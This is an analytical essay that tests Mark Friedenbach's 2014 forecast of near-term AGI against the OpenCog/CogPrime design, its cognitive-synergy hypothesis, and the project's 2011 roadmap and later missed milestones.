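# Claims that artificial general intelligence is one to two decades away, or two to five years with funding, and the evidence for them

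## The 2014 forecast and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, about the full range of intellectual work that a human can. A program that kept a firm's accounts and then learned Portuguese and organic chemistry would be a plausible example. Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Narrow systems mostly lack generalisation, the ability to do well on tasks or data outside those they were built or trained for. A spam filter generalises a little when it catches a type of fraud that appeared only after its training ended.

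Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In 2014, Mark Friedenbach posted one of the shorter ones on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the future of AI. He wrote that AGI was one to two decades away, or two to five years if a well-funded project started at once. Friedenbach was a programmer who had spent years studying OpenCog, an open-source project that aims to build AGI. OpenCog's founder, Ben Goertzel, had been making similar forecasts since 2006. Friedenbach also gave reasons for his dates, and by December 2026 enough time has passed to test much of both.

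### The exchange and its figures

The forecast first appeared as a comment on *Will AGI surprise the world?*, a mid-2014 post by Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Muehlhauser was responding to his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected the public to treat each advance in AI as one more press release. Muehlhauser thought events would unfold more as they had with global warming. Once prestigious scientists said openly that AI was perhaps two to six decades off, governments and funders would start to respond, though probably not well enough. He also saw a "worryingly non-negligible chance" that AGI would arrive without warning.

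That last possibility worried Friedenbach. "We have the tools, and we have the technology to do AGI now," he wrote, and he thought ten or twenty years was too short for society to react meaningfully. He wanted researchers on "friendly" AI (AI whose goals are safe for people) to switch to work that could produce results soon.

When another reader asked why he thought AGI so near, he split the claim into several estimates, and he added one more later in the thread. Counted from 2014, they give these dates:

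| Condition | Time stated | What would exist at the end | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work goes on at its existing pace | 10 to 20 years | AGI | 2024 to 2034 |
| Money is no concern; the project uses publicly known designs | about 5 years | a first, self-improving AGI | 2019 |
| Money is no concern; the project uses Friedenbach's own simplified design | 2 years | a "seed-stage" AGI that answers questions | 2016 |
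| The right people work on the simplified design "in a basement" | 3 to 4 years | the same | 2017 to 2018 |

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts AI predictions into types before judging them, and Friedenbach's estimates need sorting too. The estimate of 10 to 20 years is an unconditional forecast, so it can be checked by date alone, and its window runs until 2034. The shorter figures are conditional forecasts, which apply only if a stated condition holds, in this case funding. The absence of AGI in 2019 therefore refutes the five-year figure only if somebody had paid for the project in 2014. If nobody did, one has to ask whether the plan behind the figure was sound.

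The estimates also refer to different milestones. The two-year figure is for a seed AI, a limited first system meant to improve itself until it reaches general intelligence. For example, a weak program might rewrite its own search routine to run faster, then use the extra speed to find the next rewrite. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, had already proposed using a seed AI to reach smarter-than-human intelligence, with 2010 as the target date and 2005 as the preferred one. Friedenbach's five-year figure also came from a remark that all the pieces of a seed AGI already existed and only needed assembling. The funded dates therefore mark when a machine would start to improve itself, without specifying how long it would then take to reach human level. Friedenbach left out this distinction when he summed up his position, saying only that AI was two to five years away.

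### The grounds he gave

Friedenbach said he based his estimate of 10 to 20 years on published project plans, the opinions of the people who wrote them, his own evaluation of OpenCog's code, and what was known about efforts at Google and a few smaller start-ups to make narrow AI more general.

The first two come from the same small group. OpenCog had published a roadmap for 2011 to 2023 that ended in human-level AGI, with the caveat that planning at so broad a level is "necessarily uncertain". Friedenbach's window opens a year after the roadmap ends, so he had allowed for some delay, possibly a lot. As for the authors' opinions, Goertzel wrote in *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010) that he really believed CogPrime could work. CogPrime was the design for a mind that OpenCog was meant to implement. He had been refining it since about 1996, and he estimated that he and his colleagues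 had implemented maybe 40% of it. He warned in the same passage that 40% of a brain does not do 40% of what a whole brain does.

This warning makes it harder to forecast from the project's progress. If the parts do little until nearly all of them are in place, a half-built system cannot show whether the finished one would think. Friedenbach's reading of the code has the same limit. It could show how much of the design existed, but CogPrime's critics doubted the design itself. He did at least read the code as an outsider, a bitcoin developer who had studied OpenCog privately almost from the time it became open source.

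Only the work at Google and the start-ups was separate from OpenCog, and Friedenbach wrote least about it, without naming any system. When a reader asked what new kinds of narrow AI to expect in the next few years, he said he did not feel qualified to predict them. He kept up with the field mainly because his own design borrowed from it.

Later in the thread he added an argument from computing power. A reader who guessed at the 2070s, and admitted having no solid basis for the guess, asked for evidence firmer than a hunch. Friedenbach called 2070 "a crazy late date" and pointed to the extrapolations of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which put human-level AI at around 2029. He argued that even if engineers could do no better than simulate a human brain directly, that would be feasible in the 2030s, or in the 2040s if the simulation had to include the inner workings of the cells. The reader answered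 that Kurzweil counted only computing power. People in 1900 had the resources to make a computer but could not, because nobody knew how. In 2014 nobody understood even the nervous system of a nematode worm, so engineers with a powerful enough machine might still have lacked a model of the brain to simulate.

### From a design to a date

Friedenbach approached the forecast as a project manager would. He wrote that to find out how long a self-improving AGI will take, one should find or create a design for it and turn the design into a project plan. One should then fill in the plan, do research to reduce the uncertainty as much as possible, record which tasks depend on which others, and find the critical path.

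The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another. If the foundations of a house take two months, the walls three and the roof one, the house takes at least six months, no matter how quickly someone else finishes the garden. More money could pay for more bricklayers and perhaps cut the walls to two months, but the roofers would still have to wait for them. When Friedenbach gave a figure of two years for a project with "infinite resources", he meant the length of the chain after money had shortened it as much as possible.

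Friedenbach cut his estimate from five years to two by making the design smaller. In the thread, he described the procedure as an exercise for his critics. They were to draw a diagram of a complete human-level AGI, with all its specialised parts and the connections between them. For each part, they were to ask whether the remaining parts could recreate it, given the right inputs and enough processing power. If so, they would delete it; otherwise, they would replace it with the least capable version that would still let the system rebuild the rest. They would continue until they could remove nothing more, then repeat the process from other starting points, since the first result might not be the smallest. Friedenbach ended up with about a dozen general-purpose learning methods, a structure to link them, an internal language in which the system could represent anything, and some scaffolding.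 He removed the part that handled human language entirely, because he expected the seed to work that out for itself.

Some of the time saved is simply not counted, because the machine must learn whatever the programmers no longer build, and the two years do not cover that learning. Friedenbach expected the system to be very slow at first and to spend much of its time, like an infant, "dreaming" over its memories to find ways to improve itself. He did not estimate how long this would last.

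A forecast built in this way takes the inside view, which works from the details of the plan, while the outside view works from how similar plans turned out. A student whose outline allows six months for a thesis is taking the inside view, and a supervisor who expects a year because the last ten students needed that long is taking the outside view. One reader asked Friedenbach whether he thought he could predict AI better than AI researchers could. He answered that asking AI researchers, himself included, was probably the worst way to get a date, and cited a study of past AI predictions in which experts had done little better than anyone else. He said people should learn the field, ask researchers which problems remained unsolved, look into those problems and form their own view.

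But many of the researchers behind that poor record had presumably done just this. Friedenbach more or less granted the point and agreed that the study's conclusion applied to him as well. He could then only ask others to repeat his investigation, which is a reasonable request but gives a reader no reason to prefer his estimate in the meantime.

Muehlhauser later reviewed AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In the review, which he updated in 2016, he argued that over the long term it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than which technical solution will let them do it, because economic incentives influence the capability more strongly. Friedenbach, by contrast, had based his forecast on a particular solution, so his date could turn out right for reasons he never gave if a quite different kind of system reaches AGI within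 his window.

A project plan also yields a date only when the planners can list the tasks. Nobody can assign a duration to "discover how a program could understand its own code". Friedenbach believed that no such discoveries remained. He wrote that the problems of building a seed AGI were "all solvable, or more often already solved but not yet integrated". Most of the objections in the thread disputed this claim.

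### Objections and replies

Some readers partly agreed with him. One thought that most of the components existed but that joining them was the hard part, much as scientists knew what many modules of the brain do but not how the brain integrates them. Another did not fully endorse OpenCog's algorithms but shared the timeline because of recent papers on learning, planning and reasoning under uncertainty.

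A reader who had recently been in a doctoral programme in machine learning and language processing thought twenty years was at "the very soon end of plausible" and two to five years was impossible at any level of funding. The broadest knowledge systems then in use, such as Google's Knowledge Graph, combined text parsing with logical inference. They were huge and useful, and they showed both how much everyday knowledge is shallow and how hard it is to handle knowledge that depends on a complex model of the world. The reader could not see how OpenCog would overcome this difficulty.

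Friedenbach replied that OpenCog used the same traditional techniques but kept their inputs, their outputs and the rules for using them in one data structure that the system could read and change. According to Friedenbach, this allowed a narrow program to adapt to circumstances outside its programmed expertise. The reply explains how such a system might rearrange its methods, but not how methods that produce shallow knowledge would begin to produce the deeper kind, which was the reader's question.

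A second objection to the reply was that a program able to rewrite its own code is still a long way from being able to improve it. One critic wrote that without strong techniques for choosing the changes, a program with access to its own workings can only mess itself up. Another noted that programs in LISP, a programming language from the late 1950s, can treat their own code as data, and that Eurisko, a program from around 1980, could modify its own rules of thumb, but neither had led to AGI. This critic argued that representing code as data was trivial and that the hard problem was making a machine reason about code. The critic called it "completely unrealistic" to expect a machine to program at a human level within two to five years, and thought twenty years looked like "the bare minimum".

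Friedenbach called human-level programming a strawman. He said machine learning already produced classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, that were better than any people could write by hand. His own design did something similar in a strict formal language that other parts of the system could reason about, and he claimed that it wrote programs "faster, better, and cheaper" than humans could. The critic answered that a pocket calculator computes cosines faster than Newton did but isn't better at mathematics as a result. He asked whether the system could write FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in printing numbers and words, from a description in English, compete in a programming contest, or beat a standard learning method on a standard benchmark. Friedenbach reported no such result. One commenter in the thread, who broadly agreed with the criticism, compared an AGI to an alien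 that might accomplish a good deal before it could understand human language.

The critic was right to reject two to five years for programming, since no machine could program like a person by 2019. But twenty years was too high a minimum, because language models were writing code from English descriptions and doing well in contests long before 2034.

One critic made a more technical but less successful version of the self-improvement objection. It relied on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The critic argued that a system working by strict logic would therefore often be unable to prove that a rewritten version of itself was an improvement, or even that it still did the same job. Another reader pointed out that the theorem only rules out a method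 that works in every case, and that many cases can still be proved. A program could look for a promising change, try to prove it safe, and try another if it found no proof within a fixed time, as people do. A further comment noted that OpenCog's reasoning was built on a probabilistic logic, and the critic went back to look at the project. The theorem does not make self-improvement impossible, but the thread contained no evidence on whether OpenCog could find enough useful changes in practice.

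Several of these disputes stemmed from a disagreement over what AGI means. The critic with the programming tests used the term for human-level performance or better across a broad variety of cognitive tasks. Friedenbach held that an AGI had to be able to become good at a task if this served its goals and it had suitable inputs and processing power, but did not have to be good at anything in particular. By his definition, a slow, ignorant machine with the right structure would already qualify. This makes an early date easier to believe but also harder to check, because an observer would have to distinguish a program that will become more capable from one that will not.

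Friedenbach would not let others check his claim because he thought it unethical to publish AGI research, given the stakes. He asked how he could convince anyone without posting "blueprints for the destruction of humankind". The former doctoral student answered that if Friedenbach was wrong that everything was solved or solvable, nobody could tell him so while his work stayed private. Another reader suggested sending the design in confidence to a few established members of the forum, and said the estimate would begin to become credible if even one of them was persuaded. Nobody in the thread under *Will AGI surprise the world?* reported having seen it. The two-year figure is therefore supported only by his word, unlike the five-year figure, which is based on designs that anyone could read.

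## The OpenCog design and the argument that it would suffice

*Engineering General Intelligence* (2014), a two-volume book by Goertzel and his colleagues, describes CogPrime in more than a thousand pages, and Goertzel's *CogPrime Overview* (2012) gives a shorter account. Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited resources, and the limit on resources explains most of the design. He noted that even a very simple program could reach any level of intelligence if it had unlimited computing power. A real computer has to take shortcuts, and he thought that facts, skills and remembered events each call for different ones, so CogPrime has a separate method for each kind of knowledge.

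Separate research communities had already developed most of these kinds of methods for different purposes. Goertzel thought AI still mainly lacked a way to combine them. His hypothesis of cognitive synergy is that methods sharing a memory can pass problems to one another when they get stuck, and that such a combination can reach human-level intelligence.

### A common store of knowledge

Most of the methods in CogPrime read and write a single store, the AtomSpace, which lets them read each other's results and pass work to each other. The AtomSpace is a network whose links can join any number of nodes, rather than the usual two, and can also point to other links. OpenCog's developers call both nodes and links "Atoms".

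The AtomSpace records that cats eat mice using nodes for "eat", "cat" and "mouse", a link that puts "cat" and "mouse" in order, and another link that connects this ordered pair to "eat". Further links can qualify the whole statement. In one of Goertzel's examples, one link represents the claim that he is incompetent, and a second link that contains the first restricts the claim to golf.

Every Atom also has a numerical truth value and attention value. The truth value has a strength, which is an estimated probability, and a confidence, which reflects how much evidence supports the estimate. The attention value has a short-term and a long-term importance. Most Atoms have no English name, and a familiar concept usually involves a great many of them. The concept "tower", for example, has a small core of images, facts and building steps, surrounded by a wide spread of weak associations. Goertzel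 conjectured that a system that lost the core could roughly rebuild it from the associations.

CogPrime keeps some knowledge outside the AtomSpace. It stores skills as small programs, replays remembered events in a physics simulator, and uses neural networks for raw vision and movement.

### Reasoning from uncertain facts

Probabilistic logic networks (PLN) draw conclusions from statements that are only probably true. The simplest rule is deduction, which goes from "A implies B" and "B implies C" to "A implies C". Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives the standard formula for the strength s of the conclusion:

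s(A→C) = s(A→B) × s(B→C) + [1 − s(A→B)] × [s(C) − s(B) × s(B→C)] / [1 − s(B)]

Suppose that 80% of the violinists at a school play in the orchestra (A→B), and 90% of the orchestra can read music (B→C). The orchestra makes up 30% of all pupils (B), and 50% of all pupils can read music (C). What share of the violinists can read music?

The first term covers violinists in the orchestra and comes to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The rest of the formula covers the 20% of violinists who are not in the orchestra. Music readers in the orchestra make up 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of the school, which leaves 0.50 − 0.27 = 0.23 who read music but do not play in the orchestra. Since 70% of pupils are outside the orchestra, about 0.23 / 0.7 = 0.33 of them read music. Multiplying by 20% gives 0.066, for a total of about 0.79.

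This result assumes independence. Goertzel states the assumption as A and C being independent within B, but the algebra also requires them to be independent outside B. In the school, the share who can read music must be the same for violinists as for other pupils, both within the orchestra and outside it. This is hard to believe outside the orchestra, because most people who learn the violin also learn to read music. If 90% of the violinists outside the orchestra can read music, the true answer is 0.90. The error can be much larger if violinists are rare enough, because the same four inputs are then consistent with all of them reading music or with none.

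Goertzel concedes that the assumption is crude and points out that other probabilistic methods rely on similar ones. He gives an alternative formula that treats concepts as round regions in a space of features, an assumption he considers slightly less crude. This formula yields 0.72 for the school.

An error of a few points in one step would rarely matter, but a reasoner uses each conclusion as a premise for the next, so errors can accumulate. The confidence values are meant to track this. When the overall frequencies of B and C are very uncertain, Goertzel multiplies the confidences of the premises, so two premises at 0.8 give a conclusion at 0.64, and five give one at 0.33.

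Deciding which premises to combine is a harder problem. With ten options at every step, there are a million possible six-step chains, and nearly all of them produce nothing useful. Goertzel called PLN's two ways of searching, forwards from known facts and backwards from a question, "fundamentally explosive processes". PLN therefore needs guidance on where to search, and most of it has to come from CogPrime's other parts.

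### Learning programs and rationing attention

MOSES (Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search) learns skills by evolving programs. It scores a population of small programs on a task, estimates which features the better ones share, and generates new programs with those features. In Goertzel's example, a virtual dog has to find a procedure that pleases its owner when a ball is nearby and the owner says "fetch".

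MOSES first rewrites its programs in a standard form, because two programs can look different and do the same thing, as "x + x" and "2 × x" do. Goertzel reported that MOSES was dramatically more effective than genetic programming, an older evolutionary method, on relevant kinds of problem, though he wanted more tests on difficult problems. MOSES also faces a combinatorial explosion, since 20 possible instructions at each of ten positions give about ten trillion possible programs.

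The attention system, ECAN, treats importance as a currency. It gives each goal a budget and transfers some of it to the Atoms that help to achieve the goal, then from those Atoms to others that have been useful alongside them. The Atoms with the highest short-term importance get processor time first, while long-term importance determines which ones stay in memory. Goertzel acknowledged that this process is very simple without help from the other parts of OpenCog.

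He used a robot at a preschool to explain how the parts would help each other. The robot has to judge whether Bob, a new playmate, will become a regular visitor. PLN works backwards from the statement that Bob will, listing the rules and stored facts that might settle the matter. It rates each by how well similar inferences went before and repeats the procedure on the most promising, but it cannot go further if none look promising.

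Its controller can then list the people who came regularly and those who did not, and have MOSES look for a program that tells them apart. Goertzel supposed that MOSES might discover that older men wearing ties tend not to come back. If Bob is an older man in a tuxedo, the program does not quite apply. But PLN can turn it into a logical rule, infer that a tuxedo is similar formal dress, and extend the rule to Bob. The controller could also have run a simulation or formed a new concept. PLN can also help MOSES start on a new task by working out which earlier programs are likely to be relevant.

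### One request, followed through the parts

In 2010 Goertzel had just finished the book's last chapter, which describes how a complete system would respond to the instruction "Build me something surprising out of blocks". In the 2012 version, the teacher asks for something he or she has not seen before. Goertzel stressed that many processes would run at once and that the details could differ, but the account goes roughly as follows.

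Language tools translate the sentence into Atoms. The system has a built-in goal of pleasing the teacher, and the request offers an obvious way to do that, so ECAN gives the goal a large share of its currency. Some of this currency passes to the subgoal of making a new and appealing structure, and it spreads to Atoms about blocks and earlier structures. PLN then uses stored links between actions and results to choose what to do. Past experience favours trying things out in the simulator before touching real blocks.

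Records of earlier sessions also show that new concepts often surprise people. ECAN therefore directs resources to a process that blends existing concepts. This process produces "car-man", along with a lot of material that the system discards or stores for later. MOSES searches for a procedure to build the car-man's arm. PLN predicts how designs will turn out, for instance that something tall and thin may fall over. When a structure fails, its Atoms lose their short-term importance but may keep enough long-term importance for the system to recall them later.

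The teacher calls the result beautiful and asks what it is. PLN and ECAN together determine what "it" refers to, and the language tools produce the shortest adequate description, "a car man". The praise raises the importance of the Atoms and processes that contributed, which makes them more likely to be used next time.

Goertzel chose the story because it uses nearly every part of CogPrime, but he assumed that each step would succeed. He did not estimate how many useless blends the system would produce for every "car-man", or how long it would take to tell them apart. In such searches, the number of possibilities tends to grow too fast to examine. He presented the account as a thought experiment and noted that a narrow program for the same task would be far easier to write. A successful demonstration would therefore have meant little unless observers could see that general methods had produced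 it.

### From working parts to a working mind

Goertzel claimed that a system able to handle the blocks request properly would be "not that far" from adult human intelligence, although a lot of work would remain. In 2010 he argued that the design could get that far. Judging by existing computer science and narrow AI, he wrote, "all the parts are very likely to work roughly as expected". If they did, he thought, the whole system should lead to human-level AGI. He acknowledged several unsolved problems, each about the size of a doctoral thesis, but believed he could tell tractable problems of this kind from hopeless ones.

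The claim about the parts has some support from narrow AI, where logical reasoners, evolutionary search and spreading activation had all worked on real problems. But people had usually chosen those problems to suit the method and prepared the data, whereas the parts of CogPrime would have to handle whatever a child might meet in a day.

Even if each part of the design is "very likely" to work, it is also not necessarily very likely that all of them will. If a design has ten parts, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To have a 90% chance that all ten work, each would need a chance of about 99%. Goertzel lists 14 main claims in his 2012 paper and says that a reader who rejects one or more may find parts of the approach unacceptable. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all 14 were true would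 be about 23%.

The parts are not really independent. If one cause, such as hardware speed, made them all succeed or fail together, the chance that all ten work could be as high as 90%. So the 35% is not an estimate of CogPrime's prospects, but Goertzel's argument needs a reason to think the true figure is much higher.

He had a reply. Not every idea had to be entirely correct, he wrote in 2012, because a design with flaws could still get a good part of the way and show how to fix the rest. The methods also overlap, so MOSES, a simulation or a new concept might each rescue PLN. If the design could tolerate two failures among ten independent parts, its chances would improve a great deal:

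| Chance that each part works | All ten work | At least eight of ten work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% |
| 95% | 60% | 99% |

But Goertzel also argued that the parts depend on each other. He described the synergies as "absolutely critical" and expected the methods to fail from combinatorial explosions without them. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), an outside review, reports that without synergy the design would take an unreasonable amount of computing time. PLN needs MOSES to narrow its search, and MOSES needs PLN to carry lessons over from earlier problems. If MOSES fails on large problems, PLN loses a backup and one of the methods that narrow its search. The right-hand column of the table therefore applies only if any eight parts can work without the other two, which nobody had shown.

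There is even less evidence that the parts would work together as a whole. Goertzel compared the parts of a mind to the organs of a body, which work well together because evolution adapted them to each other. CogPrime's designers had to achieve the same fit by judgement, and he wrote that nobody had yet integrated such methods in the right way. He described his reasons for expecting synergies between the parts as essentially qualitative, and said that mathematics could not yet predict how a system this complex would behave, so only experiments could settle the question.

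### Experiments on cognitive synergy

The experiments were small. In 2007 and 2008 developers used a variant of OpenCog to control dogs in a virtual world. The dogs learned new behaviours from imitation and reward, responded to simple commands and questions, and explored on their own. Goertzel did not think they were nearly as intelligent as real dogs. In 2009 and 2010 developers connected OpenCog to Nao, a small humanoid robot, in what he called an extremely simplistic way.

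Other tests covered single parts or practical uses. Around 2008 Joel Pitt, an OpenCog developer, gave PLN pairs of words that often occur together in text and had it infer indirect associations between other words. A project notice on Open Hub, a directory of open-source software, describes the data as very simple. Developers also combined PLN with a language parser to generate biological hypotheses from the abstracts of medical papers, and companies used MOSES to analyse genetic and financial data.

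These projects showed that the parts ran and that some of them could run together. A test of synergy would have to compare the parts working alone with the parts working together. Researchers could give PLN, MOSES and the two combined the same problems and the same computing time, then make the problems larger. If the combination kept finding solutions after both methods had stalled on their own, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. Goertzel's overview reports no such comparison. He wrote that he had proved no theorems about the synergies and had observed them "in practice only in simple cases so far".

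Goertzel had presented cognitive synergy as a hypothesis in 2011, in *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, and work on it continued after Friedenbach's forecast. *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019) cites a 2015 paper by Goertzel and colleagues on combining probabilistic logic with evolutionary pattern recognition to make scientific inferences. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), Goertzel defined the idea mathematically and described where it might arise. For example, if PLN and MOSES get stuck with the concepts they have, a clustering process could form new ones, and if clustering goes badly, PLN or MOSES could supply it with new links. The synergies he described were still potential, and he left a detailed application to the OpenCog design for a future paper.

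### Why 40% of the design was not 40% of a mind

In 2010 Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented maybe 40% of CogPrime, but warned that this would not provide 40% of its function. One reason was that his company, Novamente, had paid for much of the work through customers' projects, so the programmers had largely built what those customers needed, which was often not what an AGI would need most.

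The other reason follows from cognitive synergy. On the simple assumption that a system's abilities come from pairs of parts working together, four of ten parts would supply only six of the 45 possible pairs, or 13%. Those four parts may contribute nothing to a task like the blocks request, which needs nearly all ten.

Goertzel acknowledged in 2012 that this made the system hard to test meaningfully until developers had nearly all of it built and running together. Testing PLN or MOSES alone might be interesting computer science but revealed little about CogPrime as a thinking machine.

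He proposed measuring progress in 14 areas of competence, from perception to building things, with tasks a young child can do, such as using a stick to get a ball out of a corner. He thought a system that performed well in half of the areas would have made very substantial progress, and at 90% it would be "almost there". These scores would be more informative than the percentage of code finished. But if the abilities emerge only once almost all of the system is in place, the scores would stay low until then, and a funder would have to pay for most of the system before learning whether it worked.

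### Hyperon and the fate of the old parts

Around 2020, OpenCog's developers began planning to rebuild the software almost from scratch. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), the old version was hard to scale up and use. Two developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a software library for neural networks, and found the combination inefficient because OpenCog ran considerably slower than the neural networks, especially when these used graphics processors. This was a serious weakness because the design relied on different methods working closely together.

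Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace but adds a version distributed over many machines, so the network can outgrow the memory of one computer. The developers considered using an existing graph database but decided against it because their searches had to match patterns with unknowns in both the query and the stored knowledge, which no existing search engine supported.

The largest addition is MeTTa, a programming language whose programs are pieces of the AtomSpace. In one of Potapov's examples, a program stores the statements that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot. It then searches for anything that fits the pattern "x is a robot", and the search returns a new statement about Sophia. MeTTa's rules and programs are in the same network as the facts, so other programs can search and rewrite them in the same way. The reasoning methods could not have examined rules written in an ordinary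 language such as Python.

Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers were tempted to create new programming languages and could easily spend a career on one without ever getting to the AGI. He thought MeTTa was different because his team had already built several prototypes and knew what it wanted to write. The language makes self-modification more convenient, but a critic's 2014 objection to Friedenbach still applies, because a program that can rewrite itself still needs a way to find changes that improve it.

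Hyperon was thus mainly a response to engineering problems. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that it rests on the same core theories of the mind as its predecessor, and they still treated CogPrime as its default design. Faster software could let the parts exchange work more quickly and allow larger experiments, but it gave no new reason to expect the whole system to reach human-level intelligence.

In his 2024 paper, Goertzel compared PLN with NARS, a rival reasoning system by Pei Wang, a former member of the Novamente team. PLN's deduction formula uses the overall frequencies of B and C, which NARS does not. When those frequencies are very uncertain, the formula reduces to its first term. In the school example, with a confidence of 0.8 for each premise, PLN then gives a strength of 0.72 and a confidence of 0.64, while NARS gives about 0.73 and 0.63. Strength times confidence is 0.46 in both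 systems, and Goertzel found that this product was often close for other kinds of inference too. The result makes PLN's arithmetic look less arbitrary, but it concerns single steps of reasoning and doesn't address the explosion in the number of possible chains.

The maintainers of the older software have given up on most of it. On its project page, OpenCog describes the AtomSpace as active, stable and supported as of 2025. It lists PLN, the attention system and the original MOSES under "fossils", experiments that were educational but "turned out to be unworkable". The developers have stopped work on these, though they think some pieces could be salvaged. They list a version of MOSES rewritten for the AtomSpace among their promising but immature projects. OpenCog describes the contents of another of its code collections as ranging "from well-polished to mostly-broken". The same page points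 to ROCCA, a Minecraft agent that learns by mining patterns and reasons with PLN.

Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET develops Hyperon separately, and its developers may not share this verdict. In 2023 Potapov still discussed writing PLN, MOSES and ECAN in MeTTa, and a bad implementation doesn't prove that the idea behind it is wrong. But in 2010 Goertzel had expected all the parts to work roughly as planned, and the maintainers later judged the original versions of three of the four main ones unworkable. Work on those versions has stopped, so the original OpenCog can no longer provide the test of the complete design that Goertzel considered necessary.

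## The OpenCog roadmap of 2011 and its author's later dates

In 2011, OpenCog's developers published a roadmap for the next twelve years. It began with a toddler-level character in a virtual world and reached "Full-On Human Level AGI" between 2019 and 2021. They also set dates for the complete test, but never ran it. In 2014, Friedenbach drew on published plans like this one.

The developers cautioned that some tasks would happen sooner or later than scheduled because OpenCog had several funders with their own goals. They could have started parts of the work planned for 2013 and 2014 at once, but had put them off because of "staff limitations" and other priorities. Extra funding might therefore bring some dates forward, though they had made little effort to estimate by how much. They also assumed that Goertzel's ideas about AGI were at least roughly right. If the ideas were "profoundly incorrect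 or incomplete", the work could take much longer.

If OpenCog missed its dates, the fault could therefore lie with its sponsors, staffing or theory, and only a fault in the theory would count against CogPrime.

### The first two years

OpenCog's *Roadmap*, a March 2011 page on the project's wiki, divided the first stage into five versions of the software. By 15 July 2011, a character in a simple world of blocks would learn from a human player, partly by imitation, and would ask and answer questions in rudimentary English. The developers planned to show this in a five-to-ten-minute video and a live demonstration, which they did not expect to be very robust. Early AI programs had also moved blocks around, but they followed fixed rules, whereas OpenCog's character would learn its behaviour. The developers hoped it could then apply what it had learned in richer settings.

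By March 2012 the character would play hide-and-seek and build its own hiding places between rounds. A hiding player has to work out what the seeker can see, so the game would test whether the system could model another mind. At the same stage, the attention system would start to guide PLN's searches. In version 1.0, due on 31 December 2012, PLN and MOSES would learn from each other's results.

The plans to connect the parts mattered most because the design depended on cognitive synergy. The developers expected to connect PLN first to the attention system and then to MOSES in less than two years. In 2017, Goertzel was still describing how PLN and MOSES might help each other.

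*OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, a draft funding proposal that Goertzel and Gino Yu also wrote in 2011, already gave a later date for the toddler. It projected a system with the general intelligence of a three- or four-year-old by 2015, given about 15 full-time staff. Yu worked with Goertzel at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where OpenCog had its main team.

In *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence*, Goertzel (2013) proposed to have OpenCog control a small humanoid robot and earn a high score on a preschool IQ test, without engineering it for that test. He called this an initial step towards a robot toddler. The robot would use abilities that his team was still prototyping for virtual characters in February 2013, two months after the roadmap's toddler was due. Under his timeline, it would attempt vocabulary questions by October 2013 and tasks with blocks and puzzles by April 2015.

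In December 2013, Goertzel (2013) estimated in *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* that a machine with the general intelligence of a three- to five-year-old would take another five years with a much larger team. His estimated date for toddler-level intelligence had moved from the end of 2012 to the end of 2018 in under three years. Goertzel had applied to the financier's foundation, and the US Justice Department later released the proposal among its files on Epstein.

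Part of this delay came from a more demanding goal. The roadmap's first toddler-level system was a game character. Later ones also had to control robots, and the last also had to prove theorems and analyse genetic data. But a team that already had a toddler-level game character would hardly have needed five years and many more people to take the next step.

### The later milestones

The remaining stages built on the toddler. The table compares the roadmap with what the developers had produced.

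| Period | What the roadmap scheduled | What OpenCog had |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | A toddler-level game character that could see, talk and reason about space | Prototypes of virtual characters |
| 2013–2014 | A complete, integrated "proto-AGI mind", robot control, language learned from experience | Partial versions of many of the algorithms |
| 2015–2016 | Agents that learn language and facts from people, robots outside the laboratory, first attempts at theorem proving | Separate experiments, such as a 2015 method for scientific inference |
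| 2017–2018 | An artificial scientist, a household robot and a virtual assistant | Tools for genetic data, and software for talking humanoid robots |
| 2019–2021 | Human-level AGI, made by combining these three | An abandoned main code base and plans to rebuild |
| 2021–2023 | Advanced self-improvement | Hyperon, the rebuilt version, still in development |

The delay was public by July 2014, when Goertzel and Yu (2014) presented *From here to AGI*. The paper described the field's most ambitious designs as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". By then, according to the 2011 roadmap, OpenCog should have been months away from a complete proto-AGI. The paper set out a new roadmap that might take "a decade or less". Friedenbach made his forecast the same year, so he could have seen that the plan was running late, though his range allowed for some delay.

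The artificial scientist planned for 2017–2018 was supposed to run a small molecular biology laboratory by itself, designing experiments, operating the equipment, analysing the results and describing them in English. OpenCog's tools did help with analysis. In 2013 Goertzel credited them with finding the first genetic basis for chronic fatigue syndrome and with learning accurate diagnostic tests for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, but people chose the questions and collected the data in those projects.

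The household robot was meant to follow instructions in English to do basic chores, and to share what it learned with other robots. OpenCog's developers did write software for Eva and Sophia, humanoid robots made by Hanson Robotics, where Goertzel was chief scientist. One part, Ghost, was a chatbot that could also take in visual information and control a robot's movements. OpenCog now lists both Ghost and the Sophia work among its abandoned experiments.

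In 2021, the roadmap's latest date for human-level AGI, the developers declared their main code collection obsolete. It holds a crude set of language tools, several chatbots and some methods for choosing actions, and some of the code no longer compiles. OpenCog describes the contents as "very far from" AGI. The developers had moved the parts they still used out of the collection, but none of those parts was an integrated mind.

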